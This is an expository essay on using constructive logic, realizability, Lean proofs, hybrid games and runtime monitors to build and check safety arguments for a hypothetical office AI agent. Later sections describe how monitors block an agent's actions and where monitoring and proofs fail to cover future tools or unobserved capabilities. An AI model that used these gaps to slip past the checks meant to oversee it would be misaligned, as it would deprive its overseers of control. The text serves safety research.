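The conclusion would follow if S were decided, but a complete register of certificates is not enough to decide S. The register shows whether a has a certificate today, whereas ¬S(a) means that a can never get one. S is decided if the firm either certifies each action on arrival or permanently bars it from certification.

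A proof by contradiction of a positive statement may also contain a direct proof. *When Agda met Vampire* (Šinkarovs and Rawson, 2026) uses this to connect Vampire, a program that searches for classical proofs automatically, with Agda, which checks constructive ones. To prove a statement G, Vampire assumes that G is false and looks for a contradiction. When every premise is a *Horn clause* (a rule of the form "if these basic facts hold, so does that one"), we can replace the contradiction with G throughout the proof. The assumption "G leads to a contradiction" then becomes "G leads to G", which is trivially true, and the last line becomes G.

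The tool automatically proved facts about complex numbers that had taken an Agda specialist about two days. The method would also work for a proof that a particular script is certified, if all the premises are Horn clauses like "If a script is signed and runs in a sandbox, it is certified."

### Arguing from two cases

Classical proofs often assume that a statement A is either true or false and reach the same conclusion in both cases. Suppose an outside vendor keeps an archive of the client records. If the vendor never moves the archive, the records stay on disks that nobody can overwrite. If it does, the records go into a vault that the agent cannot reach. So no action causes catastrophe.

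This argument is valid even if nothing yet settles whether the vendor will move the archive:

1. Suppose some action causes catastrophe.
2. If the vendor moves the archive, no action causes catastrophe. So the vendor does not move it.
3. If the vendor does not move the archive, no action causes catastrophe either, which contradicts step 1.
4. So no action causes catastrophe.

None of these steps assumes that the vendor either will or will not move the archive. The same method works for any conclusion that is a negation.

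Arguing by cases on an undecided question can fail when the conclusion is positive. Suppose the vendor will supply a recovery tool once it has made a final decision about the archive, and the two options need different tools. "The firm has a recovery tool" is then true after either decision but not yet true today. The two cases establish only the double negation, that the firm cannot be left without a tool forever, which doesn't ensure that it will have one if the records disappear tomorrow.

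In 1929 Valery Glivenko proved that if classical propositional logic proves A, intuitionistic propositional logic proves ¬¬A. The two logics therefore prove the same negations. Propositional logic has "and", "or", "if" and "not" but no "all" or "some". Fellin (2026) writes in *Unifying Conservation as Translation for General Calculi* that Glivenko was largely answering Marcel Barzin and Alfred Errera, critics who thought that intuitionism implied a third truth value.

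*Glivenko's theorems from an ecumenical perspective* (2026) notes that the first result also covers statements with "some", but not in general those with "all". The result can fail for "all" because a proof may split into cases for every action at once. Intuitionistic logic proves ¬¬(S(a) ∨ ¬S(a)) for any one action a, but not ¬¬∀x(S(x) ∨ ¬S(x)), which can be false for an agent that never stops gaining actions.

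### Certificates that arrive one stage late

*Double negation shift* is the inference from ∀x¬¬S(x) to ¬¬∀xS(x). If no action can be shown to be uncertifiable, then we cannot deny that all actions are certified. Sigekatu Kuroda singled out this principle, also known as Kuroda's conjecture, while extending Glivenko's work to "all" and "some". *Delimited control operators prove Double-negation Shift* (2010) credits Kripke with showing that intuitionistic logic does not prove it.

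To see why it fails, suppose the office agent writes one new script every week, forever, and a reviewer certifies each script exactly one week after it arrives.

| Week | Actions the agent has | Certified | Not yet certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a₀ | none | a₀ |
| 1 | a₀, a₁ | a₀ | a₁ |
| 2 | a₀, a₁, a₂ | a₀, a₁ | a₂ |
| n | a₀ to aₙ | a₀ to aₙ₋₁ | aₙ |

If we treat the weeks as the stages of a Kripke model:

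- ∀x¬¬S(x) holds every week. Each action gets its certificate a week after it arrives, so ¬S(x) never holds of any action.
- ∀xS(x) fails every week, because the newest action has no certificate yet.
- ¬∀xS(x) therefore holds every week, and ¬¬∀xS(x) fails.

Gaspar (2011) uses the same endless chain in *Negative translations not intuitionistically equivalent to the usual ones* to show that ∀x¬¬P(x) and ¬∀xP(x), which contradict each other classically, can hold together. ∀x(S(x) ∨ ¬S(x)) also fails every week in the chain, because the newest action has no certificate yet but will get one. Its negation therefore holds, even though no particular action refutes excluded middle.

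A classical logician could reply that the mistake comes from leaving out the dates. Classical logic also rejects the inference from "for every action, there is a week by which it is certified" to "there is a week by which every action is certified". This is correct, and an engineer who includes the week in every formula can safely use classical logic here. The danger arises when a safety argument contains only S(x) and the reader has to work out when it is true.

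### Agents that can reach a final stage

The shift can fail even if the list of actions never grows. For instance, it fails when reviewers work through a fixed infinite list of strings, one a day, because there is never a day when all the strings have certificates.

The shift does hold for any fixed finite list. If ¬¬S(a) and ¬¬S(b) hold, then so does ¬¬(S(a) ∧ S(b)), and we can repeat this for every action on the list.

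It also holds if every path of development reaches a final stage, after which nothing changes. Suppose ∀x¬¬S(x) holds at some stage:

1. It still holds at any final stage that the agent reaches from there.
2. At a final stage, no certificate can arrive later. So ¬¬S(a) can hold only if a already has a certificate, and ∀xS(x) holds.
3. Since every path leads to such a stage, ¬∀xS(x) does not hold at any stage along the way.
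4. So ¬¬∀xS(x) holds at the stage where we started.

The argument needs only that every stage can lead to a final stage. *First-order logic in the Medvedev lattice* (2014) credits Dov Gabbay with the result that the shift is valid on exactly the arrangements of stages that meet this condition. So the shift holds for the office agent if the firm can always stop the agent from gaining actions, clear the backlog of reviews and then permanently freeze everything, even if the firm never does so.

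Kuroda showed that adding double negation shift to intuitionistic logic extends Glivenko's first result to statements with "all". So if an agent can always reach a final stage, every classical proof of a negation remains valid. This includes proofs from a finite list of premises, because "these premises imply ¬B" is equivalent to "these premises and B are not all true", which is a negation.

The shift holds for the safety claim itself, even if the stages never end. If we replace S(x) with ¬C(x), the premise becomes ∀x¬¬¬C(x). Three negations are equivalent to one in intuitionistic logic, so this already gives ∀x¬C(x).

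### The Gödel-Gentzen translation

In 1933, Gödel and Gentzen independently found a more general way to convert classical proofs, by translating classical arithmetic into intuitionistic arithmetic. They apparently did not know that Kolmogorov had published a similar translation in 1925. According to Fellin, Gentzen withdrew his paper before publication when he learned of Gödel's result. Rumfitt's defence of excluded middle uses the Gödel-Gentzen translation.

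The table follows Gaspar's version for general first-order logic.

| Original | Translation |
|---|---|
| a basic statement P, such as S(a) | ¬¬P |
| A ∧ B, A → B, ¬A or ∀xA | the same form, with the parts translated |
| A ∨ B | ¬(¬A ∧ ¬B), with A and B translated |
| ∃xA | ¬∀x¬A, with A translated |

Every statement is classically equivalent to its translation. If a conclusion follows from some premises in classical logic, its translation follows from the translated premises in intuitionistic logic.

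The safety claim ∀x¬C(x) becomes ∀x¬¬¬C(x), which is equivalent to the original. Suppose ¬¬¬C(a). If C(a) held, ¬¬C(a) would hold too, contradicting the assumption, so ¬C(a) follows. The converse holds because any statement implies its double negation.

Now suppose the firm has a classical proof of the safety claim, and each of its premises implies its own translation in intuitionistic logic. Then:

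1. The original premises imply the translated ones.
2. The translated premises imply the translated safety claim.
3. The translated safety claim is equivalent to the original.

So the original premises imply the safety claim in intuitionistic logic too. For premises of this kind, classical logic adds no new safety theorems, even when a classical proof uses excluded middle for actions that do not exist yet.

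Many ordinary premises qualify. Rathjen (2021), in *No speedup for geometric theories*, shows that every *geometric implication* implies its own translation. In its main form, this is a statement "for all x, if A then B" in which A and B contain only basic statements, contradiction, "and", "or" and "some". Each of these is a geometric implication:

- If an action runs under the restricted account, the backups survive it.
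- If an action sends data outside the firm, some log entry records it.
- No catastrophic action leaves the backups intact.

Logicians already knew how to convert classical proofs from such premises into intuitionistic ones, but the standard method could make the proofs superexponentially longer. Rathjen's method takes a feasible number of steps.

### A premise about deployment

Some premises become stronger in translation. Let H mean "deployment does harm", and suppose the firm accepts:

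- ∀xS(x) → ¬H: if all actions are certified, deployment does no harm.
- ∀x¬¬S(x): no action can be shown to be uncertifiable.

In classical logic, the second premise implies that all actions are certified, so deployment does no harm. In intuitionistic logic, this conclusion does not follow, even though it is a negation.

The endless chain of weekly scripts shows why. Suppose the agent runs each script as soon as it writes it, and the first one does harm before anyone reviews it, so H is true from week 0. The first premise still holds, because there is never a week when all actions are certified. The second holds because every script gets its certificate a week later. But the conclusion ¬H is false.

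The translated first premise is equivalent to

∀x¬¬S(x) → ¬H

or in words, if no action can be shown to be uncertifiable, deployment does no harm. This is a much stronger promise than the original, and it is false in the chain. A classical proof relies on it without mentioning it, because the original and the translation are classically equivalent.

The original premise is not a geometric implication, because it has "all" inside its "if" part. The Russian logician Vladimir Orevkov gave a broader test in 1968, which Fellin explains as seven classes of argument for which classical and intuitionistic provability agree. Each class restricts where certain logical words may appear, so a reviewer can check an argument's form without trying to prove anything. The deployment argument does not belong to any of the seven.

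The firm could avoid the problem by ensuring that its agent can always reach a final stage. Double negation shift would then give ¬¬∀xS(x), and ¬H would follow. But this makes the first premise harder to justify. If a script did harm in week 3, H would still be true at a final stage where all actions are certified, so the premise would be false. To accept the premise, the firm must already have a reason to think that no script does harm while waiting for review.

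A better solution is to replace the first premise with one about individual actions:

∀x(S(x) → ¬C(x))

Let S(x) mean that action x is certified, and C(x) that it causes catastrophe. If an action is certified, it does not cause catastrophe. Together with ∀x¬¬S(x), this implies the safety claim ∀x¬C(x) in intuitionistic logic. To prove it, suppose C(a). Since S(a) would imply ¬C(a), we have ¬S(a). This contradicts ¬¬S(a), so ¬C(a).

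The argument works despite the backlog because a certificate records something that was already true of the action. It fails if the review makes the action safe, say by removing a dangerous command from the script, unless the firm counts the edited script as a new action. If the reviewers certified each script on its own, the argument also does not cover harm that arises only when scripts run together.

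### Statements of arithmetic that both logics prove

The translation alone does not preserve positive conclusions. If F is decidable and classical logic proves ∃yF(y), the translation gives only ¬¬∃yF(y). In arithmetic, though, we can recover the original statement for an important class of theorems.

*Peano arithmetic* is the standard classical theory of the natural numbers, and *Heyting arithmetic* has the same axioms but uses intuitionistic logic. The two theories prove exactly the same statements of the form

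∀x∃yF(x,y)

where F is a condition that a program can check for any given x and y. For example, suppose we number the possible states of a frozen copy of the office agent's system. F(x,y) could mean that a recovery program started in state x has restored the client records by step y. If Peano arithmetic proves that the program always succeeds, so does Heyting arithmetic.

Harvey Friedman's proof uses a trick that Šinkarovs and Rawson compare to their own. Write φ for ∃yF(x,y), and suppose Peano arithmetic proves φ.

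1. By the Gödel-Gentzen translation, Heyting arithmetic proves ¬¬φ. Written out, this is (φ → ⊥) → ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction.
2. Choose any statement A. In the proof of ¬¬φ, replace ⊥ with A, and replace every other basic statement B with "B or A". Friedman showed that the result is still a valid proof in Heyting arithmetic.
3. This replacement turns φ into a statement equivalent to φ ∨ A. So Heyting arithmetic proves ((φ ∨ A) → A) → A.
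4. Now let A be φ itself. This gives ((φ ∨ φ) → φ) → φ. The part before the last arrow is trivially true, so Heyting arithmetic proves φ.

The argument needs a theory that can prove its own axioms after both kinds of replacement. Arithmetic can do this, partly because making these replacements in an instance of mathematical induction gives another instance. If the firm adds premises about its agent, it has to check that they meet this requirement too. Horn clauses do, but the premise about deployment already fails at the first replacement.

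Whether a proof by contradiction survives also depends on the form of the statement. Suppose the firm wants to prove that, from every state x, there is a step y after which the records remain intact at every later step z. This has the form ∀x∃y∀z, and Heyting arithmetic does not prove every theorem of Peano arithmetic of this form. *Conservation theorems on semi-classical arithmetic* (Fujiwara and Kurahashi, 2021) shows that Heyting arithmetic proves all of them once we add excluded middle for statements of the form "some number passes this mechanical check", and that no weaker addition is enough.

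Finally, the result applies only to what arithmetic can prove. According to Fujiwara and Kurahashi, a theory between Heyting and Peano arithmetic proves the same ∀∃ statements as Peano arithmetic exactly when it obeys *Markov's rule*: if the theory proves ¬¬∃yF(y), where F is mechanically checkable, then it also proves ∃yF(y). Heyting arithmetic obeys this rule, although it does not prove Markov's principle, the implication ¬¬∃yF(y) → ∃yF(y). The engineers whose test system lost its records cannot use the rule and still need Markov's principle for their search, because their evidence that some input erases everything came from an incident, not a proof in arithmetic.

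## What a constructive safety proof computes

Given a constructive proof that some input erases the client records, engineers could work out the input from the proof instead of searching for it. In 1945 the logician Stephen Kleene defined what counts as computational evidence of this kind for every statement of arithmetic. The evidence is encoded as a number, called a *realizer* of the statement, which is often the code of a program.

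### Kleene's definition

The table follows the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. "Program e" means the program with code number e.

| Statement | When the number e realizes it |
|---|---|
| an equation | the equation is true |
| A ∧ B | e codes a pair (f, g), where f realizes A and g realizes B |
| A ∨ B | e codes a pair (f, g); if f is 0, g realizes A, and otherwise g realizes B |
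| A → B | given any realizer of A, program e stops and outputs a realizer of B |
| ¬A | no number realizes A |
| ∀xA(x) | given any number n, program e stops and outputs a realizer of A(n) |
| ∃xA(x) | e codes a pair (n, g), where g realizes A(n) |

The intuitionistic account of proof left open what counts as a "construction". Here it is a computer program.

For example, the following statement means that every number is even or odd:

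∀x∃y(x = 2y ∨ x = 2y + 1)

A realizer is a program that takes any x, finds y and reports which equation holds. Suppose we code the pair (f, g) as 2^f × 3^g. Given 7, the program works as follows:

1. It finds y = 3 and chooses the second equation, because 7 = 2 × 3 + 1.
2. Any number realizes a true equation, so it uses 0. Its choice is the pair (1, 0), with code 2¹ × 3⁰ = 2.
3. Together with y, this gives the pair (3, 2), with code 2³ × 3² = 72.

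So the program outputs 72. Given 6, it chooses the first equation and outputs 24.

In 1947 David Nelson proved that if Heyting arithmetic derives a statement from premises that have realizers, the statement has a realizer too. His proof turns each step of a derivation into a step of a program. For example, to infer B from A → B and A, we run the program for A → B on the realizer of A. *Constructive Hybrid Games* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) describes the general correspondence between a constructive proof of a specification and a function that provably implements it.

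A statement can also have a realizer that nobody knows. *An introduction to Kleene realizability* (Miquel, 2021) gives the example of the statement that at least one of e + π and eπ is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any non-zero polynomial with integer coefficients. If neither were transcendental, the roots of X² − (e + π)X + eπ would not be transcendental either, but those roots are e and π, which are. This proof does not show which of the two numbers is transcendental, and the question is still open. Similarly, some number codes the input that erased all the records in the engineers' test system, but their argument does not supply it.

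### What different safety statements yield

Suppose the firm describes a copy of its system in arithmetic and gives every action and situation a number. Let C(x) mean that action x causes catastrophe, and let R(s,a) mean that action a is right in situation s.

| Statement | What a realizer contains |
|---|---|
| ∃xC(x) | a catastrophic action, with evidence that it is catastrophic |
| ∀x(C(x) ∨ ¬C(x)) | a classifier, which sorts every action into catastrophic or not |
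| ∀s∃aR(s,a) | a policy, which returns a right action for every situation |
| ∀x¬C(x) | nothing useful; any program that always stops will do |

The last row is the safety claim itself. Its realizer must output a realizer of ¬C(n) for every action n. If nothing realizes C(n), every number realizes ¬C(n), so a program that ignores its input and outputs 0 realizes the claim. The same program works for every safe agent.

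The firm can write this program before it knows whether its agent is safe. According to *Exercises in Realizability* (van Oosten, 1991), the same is true of all *almost negative* statements, which are built from statements of the form "some number passes this mechanical check" using only "and", "if" and "all". ("Not A" counts as "if A, then 0 = 1".) From the form of such a statement alone, we can write a program that realizes it if it is true. If it is false, nothing realizes it. The safety claim is almost negative when C is mechanically checkable. The evidence for safety then lies entirely in the proof that the program is a realizer.

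Safety claims are still useful as premises in a proof that yields a policy. By Nelson's theorem, the firm can add premises about its agent if it can supply a realizer for each one. For "no action under this account alters the backups", the program that outputs 0 is enough, provided the premise is true. The firm therefore doesn't need to write a special program for each safety claim.

### Strengthening the safety claim

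Also proving the classification claim ∀x(C(x) ∨ ¬C(x)) does not help. Once the firm has proved that no action causes catastrophe, a program that always answers "not catastrophic" is a correct classifier.

It is more useful to replace the negation with something that a program can find. Let I(x,y) mean that copy y of the client records is intact after action x. A catastrophe is then an action that leaves no intact copy. Compare these two claims:

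- ∀x¬¬∃yI(x,y): no action leaves the firm without an intact copy.
- ∀x∃yI(x,y): after every action, there is an intact copy.

The claims "no action causes catastrophe" and "after every action, there is a copy from which the firm can restore its records" are equivalent in classical logic. Realizers of the first, the safety claim, are useless. A realizer of the second is a program that takes any action and identifies such a copy. The argument from backups already proves the second claim if it shows that a particular backup survives. An engineer who writes only the first claim as the conclusion discards the information about which copy survives.

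Berger and Oliva (2026), in *Uniform Realizability Interpretations*, describe another method, which keeps the negation but changes what counts as a realizer of a contradiction: a number *a* realizes a contradiction when it has some chosen property *P*. Suppose *P*(*a*) means "*a* is a log entry that records a breach of the account's restrictions". A realizer of ¬*C*(*x*) is then a program that turns evidence that *x* caused catastrophe into such a log entry. After an accident, the engineers could run this program to find the safety assumption that failed.

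This program requires more from the premises. For each basic premise, the firm must supply a number a such that either the premise is true or a encodes a record of a breach. If breaches can occur without leaving a log entry, the firm may have no such number.

The same idea explains Harvey Friedman's trick for recovering an existence claim from its double negation. Suppose φ is a program that realizes ¬¬∃aP(a) in the new sense. Then φ takes any program that turns numbers satisfying P into numbers satisfying P, and outputs a number satisfying P. The program that returns its input unchanged is such a program, so running φ on it gives a number satisfying P.

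### Scripts that no program can classify

Some classification claims are true in classical logic but have no realizer. The standard example is "every program either stops or runs forever". A realizer would be a classifier that always gives the right answer. If there were one, we could write a program d that runs the classifier on its own code and then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The classifier would be wrong about d, so no such classifier exists.

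This also affects scripts. Suppose the office agent can write any script, nothing limits how long a script may run, and the agent's account can delete the backups. For any program p, the agent could write this script:

*Run p. When p stops, delete the client records and every backup.*

If p is harmless, the script causes catastrophe exactly when p halts. A program that could classify every script would therefore solve the halting problem. So ∀x(C(x) ∨ ¬C(x)) has no realizer, and every number realizes its negation. This negation holds because no program can classify every script, even though the list of possible scripts is fixed, whereas the similar negation in the example of weekly scripts and late certificates held because the list kept growing.

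A time limit removes the obstacle. If the firm stops every script after a minute, a classifier can run each script on a copy of the system for a minute and check the records.

The firm can also ask for less than a complete classification. Let V(x) mean that script x goes to a human reviewer before it runs. A realizer of ∀x(¬C(x) ∨ V(x)) is a filter that either clears each script as harmless or sends it for review. But a filter that sends every script for review is also a realizer, so the firm still has to check how many scripts the filter clears.

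Berger and Oliva describe another approach, which Federico Aschieri and Stefano Berardi call learning realizability. The program starts with an empty record of known examples. It runs as if no example of the kind in question exists, and adds one to the record when a contradiction reveals it. This gives a computational meaning to excluded middle for statements of the form "some number passes this check". The method is reasonable for tests on a copy of the system, but on the live system the first example of a catastrophic script could destroy the firm's records.

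### What the program receives

A realizer of a universal statement must work for actions that nobody has thought of yet, but it can only receive an action as a number. Van Oosten notes that we must fix in advance how realizers code information about the objects in the domain. The firm therefore makes an assumption about what new actions its agent could become able to take when it chooses a format.

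Berger and Oliva make this choice explicit by reading "every natural number has property A" as "for all n, if n is a natural number, then A(n)". The program receives a realizer of the "if" part, which may contain a lot of information about n or very little. The table applies their options to the claim that every action has a recovery plan.

| What the program receives | What it must output |
|---|---|
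| an exact description of the action | a plan that works for this action |
| a limit on the action, such as a list of permissions it cannot exceed | one plan that works for every action within the limit |
| nothing | one plan that works for every action |

A less detailed format is easier to apply to future tools, because the firm may know a new tool's permissions before it knows what the tool does. But the program must then output a plan that covers everything those permissions allow.

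Suppose the format in June contains the text of a script and the permissions of the account that runs it. A program that realizes the claim will also work for scripts the agent writes in July. But if the firm connects the payments system, the effect of a script may depend on settings on the vendor's server, which the format leaves out. The program still receives the same number, so the plan it returns may no longer work. To trust the program in July, the firm has to assume that the format can describe every future action, and that each description includes everything that matters for recovery.

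Kleene's definition has a fixed domain, the natural numbers. Van Oosten lists a version that adds Kripke's stages, where new evidence can also appear. In this version, a program realizes A → B at a stage only if it also works on every realizer of A that appears later. This is closer to what the firm needs, but someone still has to show that the program will handle later evidence.

### One policy for every situation

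*Radical Intuitionistic Rundumschlag*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, an online forum with many discussions of AI safety, applies this kind of reasoning to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. It contrasts two statements:

- ∀s∃aR(s,a): in every situation, some action is right.
- ∃f∀sR(s,f(s)): there is one policy f that gives a right action in every situation.

According to the post, people usually state the alignment problem in the first form but need the second, and constructive logic does not allow the step from the first to the second unless someone constructs f.

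This puts the difficulty in the wrong place. In the intuitionistic account of proof, anyone who proves the first statement has already constructed f. The proof is a method that turns any situation s into an action a and a proof that a is right. In Kleene's version, we run the realizer on s and take the first member of the pair it outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the corresponding rule for Heyting arithmetic. If Heyting arithmetic proves ∀x∃yA(x,y), then for some program it also proves that the program halts on every x and outputs a y satisfying A(x,y).

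The post's worry does apply to classical proofs. Classical arithmetic proves that every program has a correct forecast, either that it stops or that it runs forever, but no program can make all these forecasts. The problem disappears if Heyting arithmetic proves that R is decidable, because even a classical proof of ∀s∃aR(s,a) then gives the policy. But decidability would require a mechanical check for whether an action is right, and few people would expect one to exist.

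The post also raises two problems that a constructive proof does not remove. The first is whether R matches what people want. If R leaves something out, the proof yields a policy that satisfies R but may not do what people want. The second came up when a commenter asked whether the post was relying on Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for all programs. Developers can avoid that theorem by assessing only the programs they build. The reply was that the difficulty is justifying "a uniform claim about one program over an open-ended environment". This is the problem of formats again, because a policy can respond only to what the description of a situation includes. It might also choose different actions for two descriptions of the same situation, even though both actions would satisfy R.

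### Realizers and truth

Linnebo and Shapiro use realizers to defend strict potentialism, which requires each truth to be settled at some stage of a process. They suggest thinking of a realizer as a "truth maker". For example, once we have generated the numbers up to 18, 5 and 13 make "18 is the sum of two primes" true. The realizer of a statement about all numbers is also a number, so the process generates it after finitely many steps.

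They present this as a heuristic and a first approximation, and the safety claim shows why caution is needed. If the claim is true, the program that outputs 0 realizes it, and its code appears at some early stage. But the code would appear at that stage even if the claim were false. Whether the program realizes the claim depends on every action, so it is hard to see how the code alone could settle whether the claim is true.

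Realizability is also a weaker reason than it may seem for doubting excluded middle for a single safety claim. If a statement A has no free variables, either some number realizes A, or none does and every number realizes ¬A, so A ∨ ¬A has a realizer. The halting example is different because one program has to answer infinitely many questions. A strict potentialist can object that this argument uses classical logic to reason about all numbers at once. That is true, but then Kleene's definition does not by itself show why excluded middle should fail for the claim that the office agent is safe.

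### Axiom reports in Lean

Engineers can check mechanically whether a proof uses classical logic if they write it in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The command #print axioms lists every axiom on which a result depends, including those it uses through other results. The reference manual for Lean gives the example of a function called nextOdd, which returns its input if the input is odd and the next number otherwise. An attached proof shows that the output is odd and is either the input or one more. The report lists three axioms:

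- *propext*, by which equivalent statements are equal;
- *Quot.sound*, which allows us to treat related objects as one;
- *Classical.choice*, which picks an object from any type that is known to be non-empty.

The standard library derives excluded middle from the axiom of choice, so a proof that uses that version of excluded middle has Classical.choice in its report. Some proofs do not depend on choice. The examples Colboubrani (2025) collected on a Lean forum include a proof of 1 + 1 = 2 that depends on no axioms and others that depend only on propext or only on Quot.sound. A sorryAx entry means that the proof has a gap.

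The report may list Classical.choice even when the argument doesn't need it. For example, the proof for nextOdd splits into two cases, depending on whether the input is odd. A program can check whether a number is odd, but the command that splits the proof uses excluded middle anyway. If the report lists nothing beyond the first two axioms, the proof is constructive.

The function nextOdd also runs normally, returning 5 for both 4 and 5. As *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* explains, Lean discards proofs when it compiles a program, so classical reasoning inside a proof doesn't prevent the program from running. But if a definition uses choice to produce its output, the programmer has to mark it as "noncomputable", according to course notes from Lean Forward.

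Lean discards proofs when it compiles a program, so engineers cannot get a policy by compiling a proof that "in every situation, some action is right", even if the proof is constructive. The course notes use the choice axiom to get a function from this statement, so the LessWrong post is right, for Lean, that this step needs an extra principle. Engineers can avoid this step by writing the policy as a program and attaching a proof that its actions are right, as the manual does for nextOdd.

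## Controllers and monitors obtained from proofs

A policy for the office agent has to work whatever the agent's surroundings do. The same is true of controllers for cars and robots, for which Bohrer and Platzer designed *constructive differential game logic*. The logic treats a system and its surroundings as two players in a game. A proof that the system can reach its goal, whatever its surroundings do, gives a winning strategy that a computer can carry out.

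Players can make single moves, such as choosing an acceleration, and differential equations describe what happens between moves. For a game α and a goal φ, ⟨α⟩φ means that the player in control has a computable strategy for making φ true at the end, and [α]φ means that the waiting player has one. To express that a system can keep φ true, we let the opponent decide after each round whether to play another, so φ has to be true after every round.

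### A car that must stop at a line

In Bohrer and Platzer's main example, a car starts at rest and has to stop exactly at a line without ever crossing it. They use only symbols, but suppose the line is 100 metres away and the car can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s². The controller chooses an acceleration. The opponent then decides how long to wait before the controller can choose again, between half a second and one second. (Without a lower limit, the opponent could take ever shorter turns, so that the car never arrived.)

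At speed v, the car needs v²/4 metres to stop. The controller chooses the highest acceleration that leaves enough room to stop even if the opponent waits a full second.

| Position (m) | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration chosen (m/s²) | Room left after a full second (m) | Room needed to stop (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36.9 | 12.1 | +2.00 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 43.2 | 13.1 | +0.07 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| 50.0 | 14.1 | −2.00 | 36.9 | 36.9 |

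From the first row, the car reaches the second row if the opponent waits half a second and the third row if the opponent waits a full second. The strategy includes a suitable response in each case. The proof also gives a minimum distance that the car covers in each unfinished turn, about 15 centimetres here, to show that the car cannot approach the line forever without reaching it.

However, the published formula for the acceleration fails when the car is just short of the line. Suppose the car has 6.25 centimetres left and is moving at 0.5 m/s. Braking at 2 m/s² would stop it at the line, but the formula gives only 1 m/s², which stops it 6.25 centimetres beyond it. The algebra covers only the car's position after a full second. By then, the equations put the car back where it started braking, although the model does not allow it to reverse. The controller can avoid the error by continuing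 to brake at 2 m/s², but a program extracted directly from the proof would contain it.

Bohrer and Platzer wrote this proof by hand. A year later, *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2021) introduced Kaisar, the first language and proof checker for the logic. The user writes the strategy as a program and adds the proof as notes beside the relevant lines. Bohrer and Platzer used Kaisar to reproduce and extend earlier proofs about driving in one and two dimensions.

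### Strategies that exist but cannot be computed

Platzer's earlier differential game logic is classical, so its proofs show only that a winning strategy exists. For example, in one game the opponent names a program and the controller has to say whether it will ever stop. Classically, the controller has a winning strategy, but no computer can carry it out, because that would require solving the halting problem.

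Even the car raises a similar difficulty. A classical proof can assume that the car is before the line, at it or past it. A program that receives the position to ever more decimal places can discover that the car is not at the line, but it can never confirm that the car is exactly there. Bohrer and Platzer avoid the comparison by using the smaller of two numbers, which a program can calculate to any accuracy without knowing which number is smaller. Where a proof needs a comparison, they suggest a weaker goal, such as stopping within a small distance of the line.

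Only the controller's choices have to be computable. Its strategy must work against any move the opponent makes, including moves that no program could produce. This also suits an office agent, because its environment includes people and vendors.

### Carrying a strategy to another game

*Refining Constructive Hybrid Games* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) added a way to reuse strategies. One game *refines* another if there is a method for turning any winning strategy for the first into a winning strategy for the second, whatever the goal.

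For example, the car's strategy still works if the opponent may wait at most 0.8 seconds, because the opponent has only lost options. It also works if the car gets better brakes, since the controller can ignore them. But it can fail if the opponent may wait two seconds. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² from the first row of the table, it can reach 65.1 metres at 16.1 m/s. It then needs another 65.1 metres to stop but has only 34.9.

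Whether a proof about the office agent still holds when the agent gets a new tool therefore depends on whose move the tool adds. If the firm has proved that the agent can always restore a deleted file, a new tool gives the agent another option, and the old strategy still works. But for the safety claim, the agent's choice of action counts as the opponent's move, because the claim has to hold whatever the agent does. A new tool then adds a move that the old proof did not cover.

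Refinement also lets engineers build a strategy into a system. In Bohrer and Platzer's example, one player stands on each side of a cart, and each pushes or pulls with the same force. The player on the right can keep the cart still by always opposing the other player's force. Replacing this player's choices with that rule gives a system with two possible rounds, one for each choice by the player on the left. Bohrer and Platzer prove that the new system keeps the original guarantee and refines the original game. Engineers can then use tools for systems with only one player.

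### Checking that the proof still applies

A proof about a model applies to a real system only if the system behaves like the model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and Platzer developed to check this while the system runs.

Suppose engineers have proved that a safety condition holds in a model after any number of rounds of control and motion. ModelPlex uses the model to derive a formula that compares the readings before and after a round to check whether the model allows it. If the model allows every round so far, the proof guarantees that the condition still holds. If the model does not allow a decision by the controller, the monitor can override it with a safe alternative, such as braking. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems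 that sensors can only partly observe.

Platzer illustrates the method with a bouncing ball. The proof that the ball never rises above its starting height assumes that it loses no speed when it bounces. A ball that falls one metre hits the ground at about 4.4 m/s, so the monitor checks that it leaves at the same speed. If it leaves at 3.5 m/s, the monitor raises an alarm because the proof no longer applies, even though the ball will rise only about 60 centimetres and the safety condition still holds.

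A similar monitor for the office agent could check which account each action would run under, and block the action if that account can delete the backups.

ModelPlex produces formulas about exact real numbers, which ordinary processors cannot calculate with. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) connected three proof tools to turn such formulas into machine code, which they tested on ordinary robot hardware. Platzer explains that the program corrects unsafe decisions by an unverified controller, which may use machine learning. When the physical world departs from the model, the program can only report the problem. According to the project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, Bohrer has since used constructive games as a new basis for this work.

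### Properties that a monitor can settle

Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) describe the general theory of monitors, which do not always come from proofs. A system produces an endless sequence of events from a finite list, called the *alphabet*. After each event, the monitor gives one of three verdicts on a property of the whole sequence: true, false or "?", which means that the events so far do not settle the question.

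Bollig defines three kinds of property, on the assumption that any event may follow any other:

- A property is a *safety property* if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it.
- It is a *co-safety property* if every sequence that satisfies it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can violate it.
- It is *monitorable* if, whatever the monitor has seen so far, some finite continuation would lead to a verdict of true or false.

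The table applies Bollig's classification to the office agent.

| Property | Safety | Co-safety | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never deletes a backup | yes | no | yes |
| The agent makes a backup at some point | no | yes | yes |
| The agent's second event is a backup | yes | yes | yes |
| The agent asks for approval at some point, or stays in its own folder forever | no | no | yes |
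| The agent makes infinitely many backups | no | no | no |

For the first property, the monitor can return false after one deletion but can never return true, because the next event could always be a deletion. A property can therefore be monitorable even if its monitor never reaches a verdict.

The monitor can confirm the property if it has a model that rules out some continuations. For example, if the firm permanently shuts the agent down, no deletion can follow, and the verdict becomes true.

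The safety claim is also stronger than the first property. If an agent is able to delete every backup but never does, it satisfies the property and the monitor reports nothing, but the safety claim is false.

### Comparison with intuitionistic logic

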